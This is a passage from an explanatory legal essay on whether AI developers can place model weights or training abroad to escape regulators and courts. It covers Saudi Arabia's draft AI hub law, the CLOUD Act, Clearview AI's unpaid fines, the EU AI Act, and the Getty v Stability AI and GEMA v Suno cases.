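Saudi Arabia has proposed opening this kind of arrangement to private companies. Its finance minister announced the idea at Davos in January 2025, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*, and its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation on 14 April. The draft mentions AI only in its title and otherwise deals with data centres, or clearly separated parts of them, which it calls hubs. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) and Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* describe three classes of hub.

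| Hub | Who could use it | Whose law would apply | What it would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own data | That government's | An agreement between the two states |
| Extended | A foreign operator, such as a technology company | The "guest country" that sponsors the operator | An agreement between the two states, and one with the operator |
| Virtual | Customers of a cloud company incorporated in Saudi Arabia | The country where the customer is domiciled or incorporated | Saudi approval of the cloud company |

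A private hub resembles Estonia's room in Luxembourg. The two states would negotiate immunities for its staff and premises, though local authorities could intervene in an emergency. In an extended hub, the guest country would have to guarantee that the operator obeyed the relevant laws. A virtual hub would be the easiest for a company to use because it requires no treaty. The customer's content would fall under the "exclusive jurisdiction" of the courts and authorities of the customer's home country.

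The host would keep several ways to withdraw protection. The Saudi Council of Ministers could end any arrangement in order to protect the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty, or if the kingdom no longer had diplomatic relations with the guest country. For virtual hubs, Saudi authorities could also act if they reasonably considered that hosting the content might be a harmful act against the kingdom "or any other state". This wording would let them act for the benefit of a third country whose government had complained.

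Law firms disagree about how long protection would last after termination. Pinsent Masons describes a minimum of 120 days for hubs in general. Yates (2025), in *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law*, applies that period only to virtual hubs and says agreements between governments would set it for the others. Even 120 days would be plenty of time to copy the weights elsewhere, but it might not be enough to find another data centre with the chips to run a large model.

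The proposal apparently remained a draft in late 2026, so companies had no protection under it yet. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide available online in May 2026, says that the government had not enacted it. The summary of DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy*, published in July 2026, lists new Saudi AI policies and consultations but not the hub law. Bahrain does have a similar law, Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018, which applies the law of a foreign customer's home state to data that the customer keeps in Bahraini data centres.

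War has made the region a less attractive place to keep the only copy of any data. In March 2026 drones struck Amazon Web Services data centres in West Asia, and airports and a stock market stopped working, according to Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies*. A host state's promise that its officials will not enter a building does not protect the building from drones. Some Gulf states may now have more reason to store their own data abroad than to host foreign data.

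### A regulator demands the weights

Suppose that a French developer stores the only copy of a model's weights in a Saudi virtual hub, that the draft has become law, and that a French regulator with the necessary legal power demands access.

The regulator could start with the developer. The company and its managers are in France and can retrieve the file, so the order would work much as it would against the firm that hoped to hide its email on Sealand. If the developer refused, a French court could punish it without any help from Saudi Arabia.

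The hub would also let the regulator seek the weights through the Saudi cloud company. Because the customer is French, French law would govern the content. According to CMS, courts and authorities in a customer's home country could issue binding orders about its data, and Saudi authorities would help enforce them. France might not get that help with an ordinary data centre abroad. If the developer had encrypted the weights and kept the key in France, the cloud company could hand over only an unreadable file, and the regulator would have to go back to the developer for the key.

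A virtual hub would therefore make inspection by the home regulator easier, so it would be a poor choice for a developer trying to avoid inspection.

The developer could set up a subsidiary in a country with no inspection law and make the subsidiary the hub's customer. That country's law would then apply, and the French regulator would lose its right to Saudi help. But French authorities could still order the parent company to obtain a file that it controlled, even if the file was held abroad. To escape such orders, the developer would have to give up control of the weights or move the whole business out of France, and a company that had really left France would have little need of the hub.

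An extended hub wouldn't help much either. If France were the guest country, it would have negotiated the agreement and guaranteed the operator's compliance with the law. If another country sponsored the hub, France would still have power over the French company. A private hub could protect weights that belonged to a foreign government, but a developer would first have to hand its weights over to that government.

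The protection is more useful against countries other than the customer's own. If an American court ordered the Saudi cloud company to produce the French developer's weights, the company could reply that Saudi law reserves the matter for French courts. This defence might not work if the cloud company has an American parent that the court could order to act, or if the developer has staff or customers in the United States. Saudi law also does not bind an American judge deciding which companies are under American jurisdiction.

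Saudi Arabia would still control the building. The virtual hub's customer would depend on Saudi authorities to intervene sparingly, and would have no treaty of its own to invoke if they didn't. HavenCo lost its machines to its host, but an AI developer's host might only copy the weights, which would be harder to notice. HavenCo had hoped eventually to keep customers' data encrypted even during processing, so that its own staff could not read it. A developer running a model in a hub would want the same protection from its host.

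### American conditions on the chips

A developer that wants to run its model in a hub, not just store it there, needs chips, which mostly come from American companies. The American export rule of January 2025 left Saudi Arabia outside the group of countries with the freest access to these chips, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law*. Computer Weekly reported that analysts thought the hub law might help the country obtain restricted chips. One possible reason is that the US government would worry less about chips in a hub under American law.

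The Trump administration dropped the rule before Saudi Arabia had enacted anything, and Nvidia announced a first shipment of 18,000 chips for the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. The plan was to install several hundred thousand over five years, but older licensing requirements remained. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it had approved chip exports to Humain, the fund's AI company, and to G42 in the United Arab Emirates. It made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, but gave few details of what the companies had to report or whether American officials could inspect the sites.

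Such conditions would not remove all of a hub's protection. A company can report how it uses its chips without handing over its customers' weights, and a developer that only stores a file may not need the chips. A French regulator would gain nothing from the conditions unless the US government chose to help it.

The promises Humain made to obtain an American licence are an especially serious problem for a developer trying to avoid the American government. The Saudi draft law could limit what Saudi courts and officials do, but it couldn't release Humain from those promises. If the United States demanded information about a customer and Humain refused, it could withhold the next shipment of chips. Humain would then have to weigh one customer's secrecy against its chip supply. If it stopped serving the customer, the developer would still have the model's weights but would need another data centre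 to run the model.

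## Microsoft's Dublin server, Clearview AI and orders that follow the company

The French regulator in the Saudi example could order a developer to fetch its own file from abroad. A court's power over a cloud company that stores the file for somebody else is less clear. American courts spent more than four years on this question in a case about one customer's emails on a Microsoft server in Dublin, until Congress passed a law in 2018 that made the server's location irrelevant. European regulators have had much less success against Clearview AI, a face recognition company in New York that holds billions of photographs and has ignored most of their orders.

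### The warrant for emails in Dublin

In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account, having found probable cause to believe that someone was using it for drug trafficking. The emails were stored in Ireland. According to the federal appeals court's ruling in the case, *Microsoft v. United States* (2d Cir. 2016), Microsoft stored each account near the location the customer gave when signing up, to reduce delays, and did not check whether that location was true. After moving an account to Dublin, Microsoft deleted the emails from its American servers, but its staff in the United States could still retrieve them with a database program.

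Microsoft handed over the account information stored in the United States but refused to fetch the emails. The government relied on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which calls this kind of order a warrant. Microsoft argued that a warrant traditionally authorises searches only on American territory. The government replied that the order worked like a subpoena, which requires its recipient to produce documents. American courts had long applied a test of "control, not location" to subpoenas, as LexBlog noted. The leading case, from 1983, concerned the commodities firm Marc Rich.

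The magistrate judge and the chief judge of the same district court both sided with the government, but the appeals court reversed them in July 2016. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the country unless Congress has indicated otherwise, and the appeals judges found no sign that Congress had foreign searches in mind in 1986. They then had to decide whether this search was foreign, since Microsoft could carry it out from a desk in America. They reasoned that the Act was mainly meant to protect users' privacy, so the search would take place where that privacy was invaded. That was Dublin, where Microsoft would seize the emails for the government. Microsoft's American headquarters made no difference, and neither did the customer's nationality or home, which the court did not know.

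For a time, storing data abroad defeated an order. The magistrate judge had pointed out that a criminal could arrange this by naming the wrong country on a form. The government could still ask Ireland for help under a treaty, but the judge considered that process cumbersome. The appeals court replied that practical difficulties could not override the text of the statute.

The ruling gave an AI developer much less protection than it gave an email user. The Second Circuit distinguished a customer's emails from a company's own records, in which only the company has a privacy interest, and did not overturn the older subpoena cases. A developer that kept its own weights on its own server in Dublin could still have been ordered to produce them, as Marc Rich's company was with its records abroad. At most, the ruling might have protected weights that a developer had stored with a cloud company, and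 only against a warrant addressed to that company.

Some judges were unpersuaded by the Microsoft ruling, even about emails. In February 2017 a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, where the ruling was not binding, ordered Google to produce emails it held abroad. One of the three appeal judges in the Microsoft case had written a separate opinion agreeing with the result, but he thought the government's arguments were stronger than the main opinion acknowledged and urged Congress to revise "a badly outdated statute" (Lynch, 2016).

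### The CLOUD Act and conflicts with foreign law

Congress did so in March 2018, twenty months after Microsoft's victory and while the case was before the Supreme Court. The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, added a section to the 1986 law. That section, the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2018), requires a provider to disclose customer data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The Supreme Court then ruled that the dispute was moot, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains.

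The Act does not define possession, custody or control, a gap that *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) examines. The gap matters little when an American company runs its own data centre, but it causes more difficulty when the data belongs to a foreign affiliate whose systems the American company may not be able to access.

A company that obeys an American warrant may break the law of the country where it keeps the data. In some of these cases, the Act lets the provider ask the court to cancel or narrow the order within 14 days of receiving it. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is not a "United States person" and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government".

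A foreign government qualifies by making a data-access agreement with the United States and giving providers a similar right to object in its own courts. Britain and Australia were the first to sign. The judge can cancel the order only if disclosure would break that government's law, the customer is foreign, and the interests of justice favour cancelling. To decide the last point, the judge weighs both countries' interests, the penalties the provider might face, the customer's and provider's links to the United States, the importance of the data and whether investigators could get it another way.

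For data in any other country, the provider has to rely on comity, an older judge-made doctrine under which courts consider foreign states' interests. The CLOUD Act preserves comity, but a provider that invokes it may still lose.

### Weights held by a cloud company

Suppose an American developer keeps its only copy of a model's weights with an American cloud company in Ireland, and prosecutors investigating a crime obtain a warrant for them. The 1986 law probably applies, even though weights are not communications in the everyday sense, because it also covers "remote computing services", which store or process customers' files. The cloud company would then have to hand over the weights. It could not use the procedure for foreign conflicts, because the developer, as a corporation formed in the United States, counts as a United States person.

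A British developer would be slightly better protected, because the cloud company could object if British law prohibited the disclosure. But that right belongs to the cloud company, which might not want to fight American prosecutors over one customer's file.

Using a foreign cloud company instead would not necessarily help the developer, as Global Data Review (2019) explains. If a European provider has an American subsidiary, prosecutors can serve the order on the subsidiary, which must produce any data it controls, even if its parent holds the data in Europe. A provider with no subsidiary may still have enough contact with the United States for a court to claim jurisdiction. The safest custodian would be a company with no American business, which rules out the largest cloud companies.

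Encryption with a key that only the developer holds would protect stored weights here, as it would in a Saudi hub. But the cloud company's machines have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the company could copy them then unless special hardware hides them from it.

The CLOUD Act also leaves a large gap, because it changed where an existing power applies but did not create a general power to inspect data. A warrant requires probable cause to believe that the data contains evidence of a crime, so an official who merely wanted to check a developer's safety report could not get one, nor could an author who suspected a developer of training on pirated books.

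### Court orders for training data

The author can sue, and under the federal rules of civil procedure each side can then demand relevant documents and data in the other's "possession, custody, or control", a phrase Congress also used in the CLOUD Act. If the developer is a defendant and can retrieve its training corpus, it makes no difference whether the disks are in California or Singapore.

OpenAI has already had to let opponents in lawsuits inspect its training data. In September 2024 it agreed with authors suing it in California that their representatives could examine the data at its San Francisco office, on a secure computer with no internet connection. In a separate suit in New York, OpenAI provided two virtual machines (simulated computers running on shared hardware) so that newspapers' lawyers and experts could search the training data for the newspapers' articles.

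The newspapers' lawyers told the court that November that they had spent more than 150 hours searching the training data when OpenAI engineers erased the results stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names, so it could not be used to trace where the articles had gone. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI disputed their account and blamed a change the lawyers had requested. The incident suggests that outsiders still face difficulties after they get access, because the training data is enormous and they depend on the developer for the machines and tools to search it.

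A host country could prohibit companies from sending such evidence abroad, but this would not necessarily stop an American court from demanding it. In the Aérospatiale case in 1987, the US Supreme Court held that a French law of this kind did not remove an American judge's power to order a French company to produce evidence, although the judge should consider France's interests. If a developer refused such an order, the judge could punish it in the lawsuit without sending anyone abroad.

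Deleting the home copy and hiding the other one is riskier still. Once a lawsuit is foreseeable, a company must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant data. If it destroys data to deprive its opponent of evidence, and nobody can restore or replace it, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the data was unfavourable, or even decide the case against the company. A developer is in a stronger position if it routinely deletes old training data before anyone threatens to sue, which it can do without a haven.

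All of this assumes that the court has jurisdiction over the developer and a valid claim to hear. In Britain, *Getty Images v Stability AI* raised the separate question of whether copyright law covers training done in another country.

### Clearview AI and the unpaid fines

Clearview AI's software copied photographs from social media, news sites and other public web pages around the world. The Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024) describes how the company converts each face into a string of numbers, called a vector, and compares vectors to find other pictures of the same person. A police officer can upload a photograph of a suspect and get back matching pictures, with information about their sources. By 2024 the database contained more than 30 billion photographs. The company has since claimed more than 60 billion, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group.

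Campaigners complained about Clearview AI to five European regulators in May 2021. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* records that all five found the company's practices unlawful. Four of them fined it, as the Dutch regulator later did, but Austria's did not. The regulators' main objection was that Clearview had no legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, or its British equivalent, for collecting images of people's faces.

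| Regulator | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| Britain | May 2022 | £7,552,800 |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for ignoring its earlier order | May 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million |

The fines in euros add up to €95.7 million. Clearview had paid none of it by April 2025, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by a Greek newsroom and an Italian partner. Clearview had apparently not deleted the Europeans' photographs either. Its former chief executive said that deleting French residents' photographs was impossible because a public photograph does not show whether someone has French citizenship. But Clearview told a German regulator that it had deleted certain data, so it could remove at least some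 records.

Greece could not deliver its decision to Clearview. The foreign ministry sent the papers to the Greek consulate in New York, but nobody from the company collected them. The Greek regulator told Solomon that it could not begin collecting the fine because Clearview had no economic activity in Europe. A Greek official said the regulator had never expected payment and had chosen the maximum fine to "name and shame" the company.

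American courts generally refuse to collect other countries' taxes, fines and penalties, and no treaty makes an exception for privacy. *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR* (Kastlová, 2024), an expert study for the EU's data protection regulators, found that GDPR fines would very probably be unenforceable in the United States. American courts are more willing to enforce judgments that compensate someone for harm, so a European who won damages from Clearview might do better than a regulator. A court could still refuse if the judgment conflicted with free speech.

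Inspection runs into a similar obstacle, because a European regulator cannot investigate on American territory without American consent. It can ask the Federal Trade Commission, the main American privacy enforcer, for help, but the commission's understandings with the Dutch and Irish regulators are voluntary and cover only conduct that is illegal in both countries, as Kastlová explains. Individuals have also had trouble finding out what Clearview holds about them. The Dutch regulator found that Clearview had failed to answer two people who asked, and the company did not respond to a similar request from one of Solomon's reporters.

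The United States was the haven for these regulators. Clearview started there and copied Europeans' photographs, rather than moving there to escape European law. Sweden's export permits of the 1970s would not have stopped it, because they depended on finding a sender in Sweden, and scraping needs no sender. Clearview says it has no office or customers in the EU, so Europe cannot threaten its trade there, which was the kind of pressure that made Britain legislate in 1984. One of Clearview's main customers is the American government's immigration enforcement agency.

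Regulators had no assets to seize and nobody to punish within their reach. Kastlová points out that if a company has assets in the EU, a regulator can act against them under local law. Google, Amazon and Meta have substantial European operations, and experts told Solomon that regulators had been able to hold such companies to account. An AI developer with European offices and paying customers is in the same position, wherever it keeps its weights.

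Europeans have therefore looked for other ways to put pressure on Clearview. The Dutch regulator warned Dutch organisations that using Clearview was illegal, and began investigating whether the company's directors were personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who might risk arrest if they travelled to Europe. These steps have little effect if the managers stay in America and the company sells to Americans.

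Clearview is still subject to American courts and cannot treat them as it treated the Greek consulate. In July 2026 a federal appeals court in Chicago threw out the company's settlement with Americans who said it had misused their photographs, partly because a representative of the nationwide group had not agreed to the deal's "meager" benefits, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

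### The British appeals

Clearview ignored its EU fines but has contested its British one in court. The first question was whether British privacy law applied to the company. That law can cover a company outside Britain if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain.

In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulator, found that Clearview's work met this geographical test. But it quashed the fine because it held that data use on behalf of foreign states was outside the law's subject matter, as DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) explains. At the time, Clearview served only law enforcement and national security agencies outside Britain and the EU, and their contractors.

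The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025 (*The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc*). It ruled that serving foreign governments did not exempt a private company, and agreed with the lower tribunal, for somewhat different reasons, that Clearview met the geographical test. It sent the case back instead of restoring the fine itself, leaving the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law, on the basis that the regulator had jurisdiction.

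Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, the judges had to consider whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour, whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether serving foreign states takes that work outside the law. The court had apparently not given judgment by early December. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reported that Clearview has argued that an order to delete data could end its business. This may explain why it is fighting the case, though an American court would probably not enforce the British fine either.

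The monitoring test also matters to AI developers who scrape the web. A developer that trains a language model on Europeans' posts is not obviously monitoring anybody. If it also sells nothing to people in Europe and has no office there, the GDPR may not apply to its training. Once it offers Europeans a service, the GDPR can apply on that basis.

### European inspection of AI models

The EU's AI Act, which also covers foreign companies, applies to a general-purpose model when the provider, usually its developer, places the model on the EU market. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, using powers in three articles of the Act:

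- Article 91 lets the Commission demand a provider's technical documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate risks on the scale of the whole Union. It can appoint outside experts and demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.
- Article 93 lets it ask the provider to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

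If a provider withholds information or access, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Moving the weights does not affect this power, because the Commission addresses its demand to the provider. Experts in Brussels can test a model through an interface while it runs in Texas or Riyadh. None of the three articles gives officials a right to enter a data centre, but they seldom need to if the provider cooperates.

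The Act also tries to avoid the problem of foreign companies having no presence in the EU. Most non-European providers must appoint a representative there before they put a general-purpose model on the EU market, though some open models are exempt. The representative must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years. The GDPR already required many foreign companies to appoint a representative, and Clearview never did. An AI provider could do the same, but unlike Clearview it would have European sales to lose, and customers whose payments a state might be able to seize.

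A developer could escape enforcement by giving up its European sales. It would then resemble Clearview, and the Commission would have little chance of collecting a fine from it in the United States. The Act may also not cover a powerful model that a developer uses only for its own research, since the model is not on the European market. Such a model would stay secret because it isn't sold, and the developer could keep the weights in its own office.

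### Reports and audits in three American states

California, New York and Illinois have more power over the American developers, which have offices, staff or customers in those states. A state can also collect a fine from a company elsewhere in the country much more easily than Greece can.

| Law | What triggers it | Main duties | Would moving the weights help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Training with more than 10²⁶ calculations; the fullest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | No, the duties belong to the developer |
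| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Being a large frontier developer with revenue above $500 million, with a link to New York | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Only if every other link to New York also ended |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Being a large frontier developer | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 | Very unlikely, since the developer must arrange the audit |

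The Californian law requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, including by its own staff. If the company moved the weights to a haven with weaker security, it might have to revise the framework, and the law prohibits materially false statements about whether the company is following the framework. But the company writes the framework itself. The state does not receive the weights and cannot easily tell from the framework whether a copy exists elsewhere.

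The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was more explicit about geography, covering only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A developer could easily move its training and servers out of New York, but to avoid the law it would also have to stop offering the model to New Yorkers. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. That is a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million, and perhaps less than the cost of moving.

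Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. This requirement comes closest to an inspection, because someone outside the company has to look at evidence. With the developer's permission, an auditor can travel to a foreign data centre or examine its records remotely. If the host country refused to let the auditor in, Illinois would still require the developer to be audited.

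## Getty Images v Stability AI and models trained abroad

Illinois can require an audit of a developer's foreign servers because the duty falls on the company. Copyright law instead regulates the act of copying, and each country's law generally covers only copying within its borders. Training an image generator requires copying millions or billions of pictures, but a developer can do this in one country and offer the finished model in another. The photo agency Getty Images tested whether British law could restrict this practice when it sued Stability AI, an English company.

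### Why Getty dropped its claim about training

In August 2022, Stability released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Getty sued in January 2023. It claimed that Stability had copied millions of its photographs to train the model, that some of the model's pictures infringed its copyright, and that others carried its trade marks in copies of Getty's watermark. It also claimed that the model itself was an illegal import.

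According to Mrs Justice Joanna Smith's High Court judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), researchers in Munich and Heidelberg designed the model, and Stability gave them computing power on a cluster of machines it rented from Amazon outside Britain. They trained it on selections from LAION-5B, a Hamburg non-profit's list of web addresses and captions for 5.85 billion images. The list contains no pictures, so someone had to download them before training could begin. Stability said the downloading also took place on the Amazon machines.

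In July 2023 Stability asked the court to throw out the training claim without a trial, and the judge refused. But at the trial in June 2025, Getty had no evidence that anyone had trained or developed the model in Britain, and it withdrew the claim shortly before closing arguments. It also dropped its claim about infringing pictures, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. A third claim, about database rights, depended on the other two, so Getty dropped that as well. The judge therefore never decided where the training took place, or whether it is legal in Britain to train a model on copyright works without a licence.

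The English court had jurisdiction over Stability because the company is registered in England, but Getty still had to show that Stability had broken a law. Getty also had to prove where the copying happened, which usually only the developer knows. The law of the country where the model was trained still applied, and Getty has also sued Stability in the United States.

Getty won part of its trade mark claim. That claim concerned pictures that reached users in Britain, so the place of training was irrelevant.

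### Are the weights an infringing copy?

Getty's remaining copyright claim relied on rules that apply most obviously to goods such as pirated books. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a person infringes copyright by importing an article into Britain, other than for private use, or by distributing one in the course of business, if the article is an "infringing copy" and the person knows or has reason to believe this. Under section 27(3), an imported article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright, even if the maker obeyed the local law.

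Getty argued that the weights were an article and an infringing copy, because making them had involved copying its photographs into a computer's storage, which would have been illegal in Britain without a licence. Stability replied that an article has to be a physical object, and that something can be an infringing copy only if it is a copy of the work.

The judge rejected the argument about physical objects. The Act treats electronic storage as copying, and she saw no reason to protect authors against copies on floppy disks but not against copies in cloud storage.

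Smith agreed with Stability, however, that an infringing copy must be a copy. Both sides relied on Sony v Ball, a 2004 case about a memory chip that held copied data for a fraction of a second. The judge in that case had treated the chip as an infringing copy while it contained the data. Getty took this to mean that only how an article is made matters. Smith took it to mean that the article must contain a copy at some point, however briefly, and she found that the weights never had. The photographs had influenced the weights during training, but the finished model did not store the photographs.

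One expert witness noted that the pictures listed in LAION-5B take up about 220 TB, while the weights of the first versions of Stable Diffusion take up 3.44 GB, about 64,000 times less. That is less than one byte for each picture on the full list, so the model cannot have stored them all.

Stable Diffusion could still have stored a few of its training pictures. The experts agreed that it can produce nearly identical versions of some of them, probably because those pictures appear many times in the data. Getty did not claim that the weights contained any of its own photographs, so the judge had no such copy to consider. A claimant with evidence that a model had memorised its works might get a different result under the same statute.

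Getty's barrister warned that companies could get round British copyright by copying works abroad and importing the results. People had a similar fear about personal data in 1978. But a payroll record sent from Stockholm to London and back would still have been the same record, whereas a developer that trains a model abroad brings back a file of numbers from which nobody can normally recover the pictures. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith answered that Parliament could not have meant the import rules to cover a model that is not a copy.

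The developer therefore benefits from turning the works into weights as well as from training abroad. If the weights did contain copies, the import rules could apply to them much as they do to pirated books. Training on text about people can turn personal data into weights too. European privacy regulators said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so privacy law may still apply to some weights.

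### The appeal and its limits

In December 2025 Smith let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" but did not let Stability appeal on trade marks. She also had the court's order state that Getty had withdrawn the training claim and that she had not decided it, according to the legal briefings website Mondaq. Tobitt (2025) reported in the trade publication Press Gazette that Getty argues an infringing copy need not be an actual copy, and that Smith saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

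Even if Getty wins, the import rules will not affect every developer. In case she was wrong about the law, Smith also found that downloading the weights to a computer in Britain counts as importing them, and that people there might have done so millions of times. But Stability also offered the model through a website, DreamStudio, which ran on servers abroad and sent users only the finished pictures. Getty accepted that this involved no import.

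A victory for Getty would therefore mainly affect developers who let the public download their weights. A developer could avoid the import rules by keeping the weights abroad and selling access over the internet, as the leading American companies already do with their best models. This is close to the data haven business Froomkin described.

University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that AI companies can train outside Britain without being subject to British copyright law. This seems right for the copying done in training, and for companies that sell only access to their models. Whether it is right for companies that publish their weights depends on the Getty appeal.

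### Where developers may copy works for training

A developer that trains a model abroad to avoid British copyright law still has to obey the law of the country where it trains, though some countries have made this easy.

| Place | Is commercial training allowed? | Can the copyright owner refuse? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes, since 2019 | The exception contains no opt-out | The use must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests |
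| Singapore | Yes, since 2021 | No, not even by contract | The developer needs lawful access to the works and may use the copies only for analysis |
| European Union | Probably, under an exception for text and data mining | Yes, by reserving the right in advance | The developer needs lawful access |
| United States | It depends on "fair use", which courts decide case by case | There is no formal opt-out, but the owner can sue | Harm to the market for the original counts against the developer |
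| Britain | Not without a licence, since the exception covers only non-commercial research | Yes | The researcher needs lawful access |

Japan's exception covers uses that are not meant to let anyone enjoy the ideas or feelings expressed in a work, and it names data analysis as an example. Under official guidance from 2024, the exception does not protect a developer who copies works partly to make a model reproduce their creative expression. Singapore's exception is narrower in some respects, since a developer cannot bypass a paywall to get the material. But it gives more certainty about contracts, because a publisher cannot remove the exception by forbidding analysis in its terms of use.

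The European position is less certain. In a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, the EU's highest court has been asked to decide whether training a language model counts as reproduction and whether the exception covers it (European Commission, 2026). The Advocate General, who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He found that chatbots may infringe publishers' rights when they retrieve and reuse press articles in real time, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. The court has yet to rule.

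American law is also unsettled. In 2025 two judges in California accepted fair use defences for training on books, in cases against Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books it had kept. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that an AI company's copying to build its training data was not fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). The company had built a legal research tool to compete with Thomson Reuters, which owned the material. The ruling may therefore not apply to a chatbot that competes less directly with the works it trained on.

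There is little evidence that developers choose where to train because of these differences. The largest American companies mostly train in the United States, where authors, publishers and record companies keep suing them. If copyright were their main concern, they would presumably go to Japan or Singapore. Chips, electricity and staff seem to matter more. Singapore, which is short of land and power, paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022.

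Stability said it used the Amazon cluster to offer computing power to academics and other non-profit researchers, which is a plausible reason unrelated to copyright. No large developer appears to have said publicly that it moved its training to benefit from another country's exception, though a company might not want to admit it.

### A Munich court judges training in America

In July 2026 a German court went much further than the English one. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and music publishers, had sued Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. The case concerned six works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) reports that Suno admitted taking the works from YouTube with software that saves streams as permanent files.

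GEMA showed that short, simple prompts could produce music very similar to the originals, which was the kind of evidence Getty lacked. The court concluded that versions of the model on German servers contained the works in reproducible form, and that storing those versions there infringed German copyright. A developer could avoid liability for storage by keeping its weights off German servers, but the court also held Suno responsible for the infringing music it supplied to German users.

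The court then applied American law to the training in the United States, carried out its own fair use analysis and decided against Suno. It distinguished the two Californian cases because nobody there had shown outputs that closely resembled the training works, or harm to the market. It ordered Suno to stop copying the works in the United States to train its model, and to stop offering in Germany the model trained on them. According to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*, no European court had ruled on AI training in the United States before.

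Getty could not have used the same route in Germany, because the court based its jurisdiction over the American training on a German law about collecting societies, which doesn't help other copyright owners. The judgment is also open to appeal, and Reed Smith (2026) cautioned that nothing was settled yet. An American court might refuse to enforce a German order about copying in America, particularly if it reads American fair use law differently. The ban on offering the model in Germany depends less on American help, because Suno has German customers to lose.

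### Copyright duties as a condition of sale

The EU's AI Act tries to make the place of training matter less. Article 53 requires the providers that the Act covers, which under Article 2 include foreign ones, to do two things about training data:

- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting owners' opt-outs from text and data mining
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training

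These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The duties also cover developers who publish their weights, although the Act exempts them from some other paperwork. Recital 106, part of the Act's preamble, says that the copyright duty applies wherever the copying took place, so that nobody gains an advantage in the European market by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere.

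Suppose a developer trains a model in Japan, where newspapers have no formal way to opt out. To sell the model in Europe, the developer still needs a policy for respecting European newspapers' opt-outs. Training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive, and the developer cannot easily remove a newspaper's articles from a model already trained on them. A rule about training may therefore affect a developer's worldwide product more than a rule about deployment.

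Critics object that this applies European copyright law abroad. Japan allows developers to copy works for analysis, and the EU is in effect telling them not to use that permission. The wording of Article 53 is also a problem, because it requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, which does not normally cover copying in Tokyo. The policy might therefore require nothing there. The recital says otherwise, but under EU law a recital cannot create a duty by itself, though it can help to interpret an article.

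Supporters reply that the Act regulates what companies sell in Europe. It does not make a developer liable for infringement for copying a European photograph in Japan, and the developer can ignore Article 53 by staying out of the European market. The EU already regulates cosmetics in a similar way, restricting the sale of products whose makers relied on animal tests abroad to prove safety. This is a good answer to the complaint about interfering with Japan, but it doesn't resolve the difficulty with the wording, which a court may eventually have to decide.

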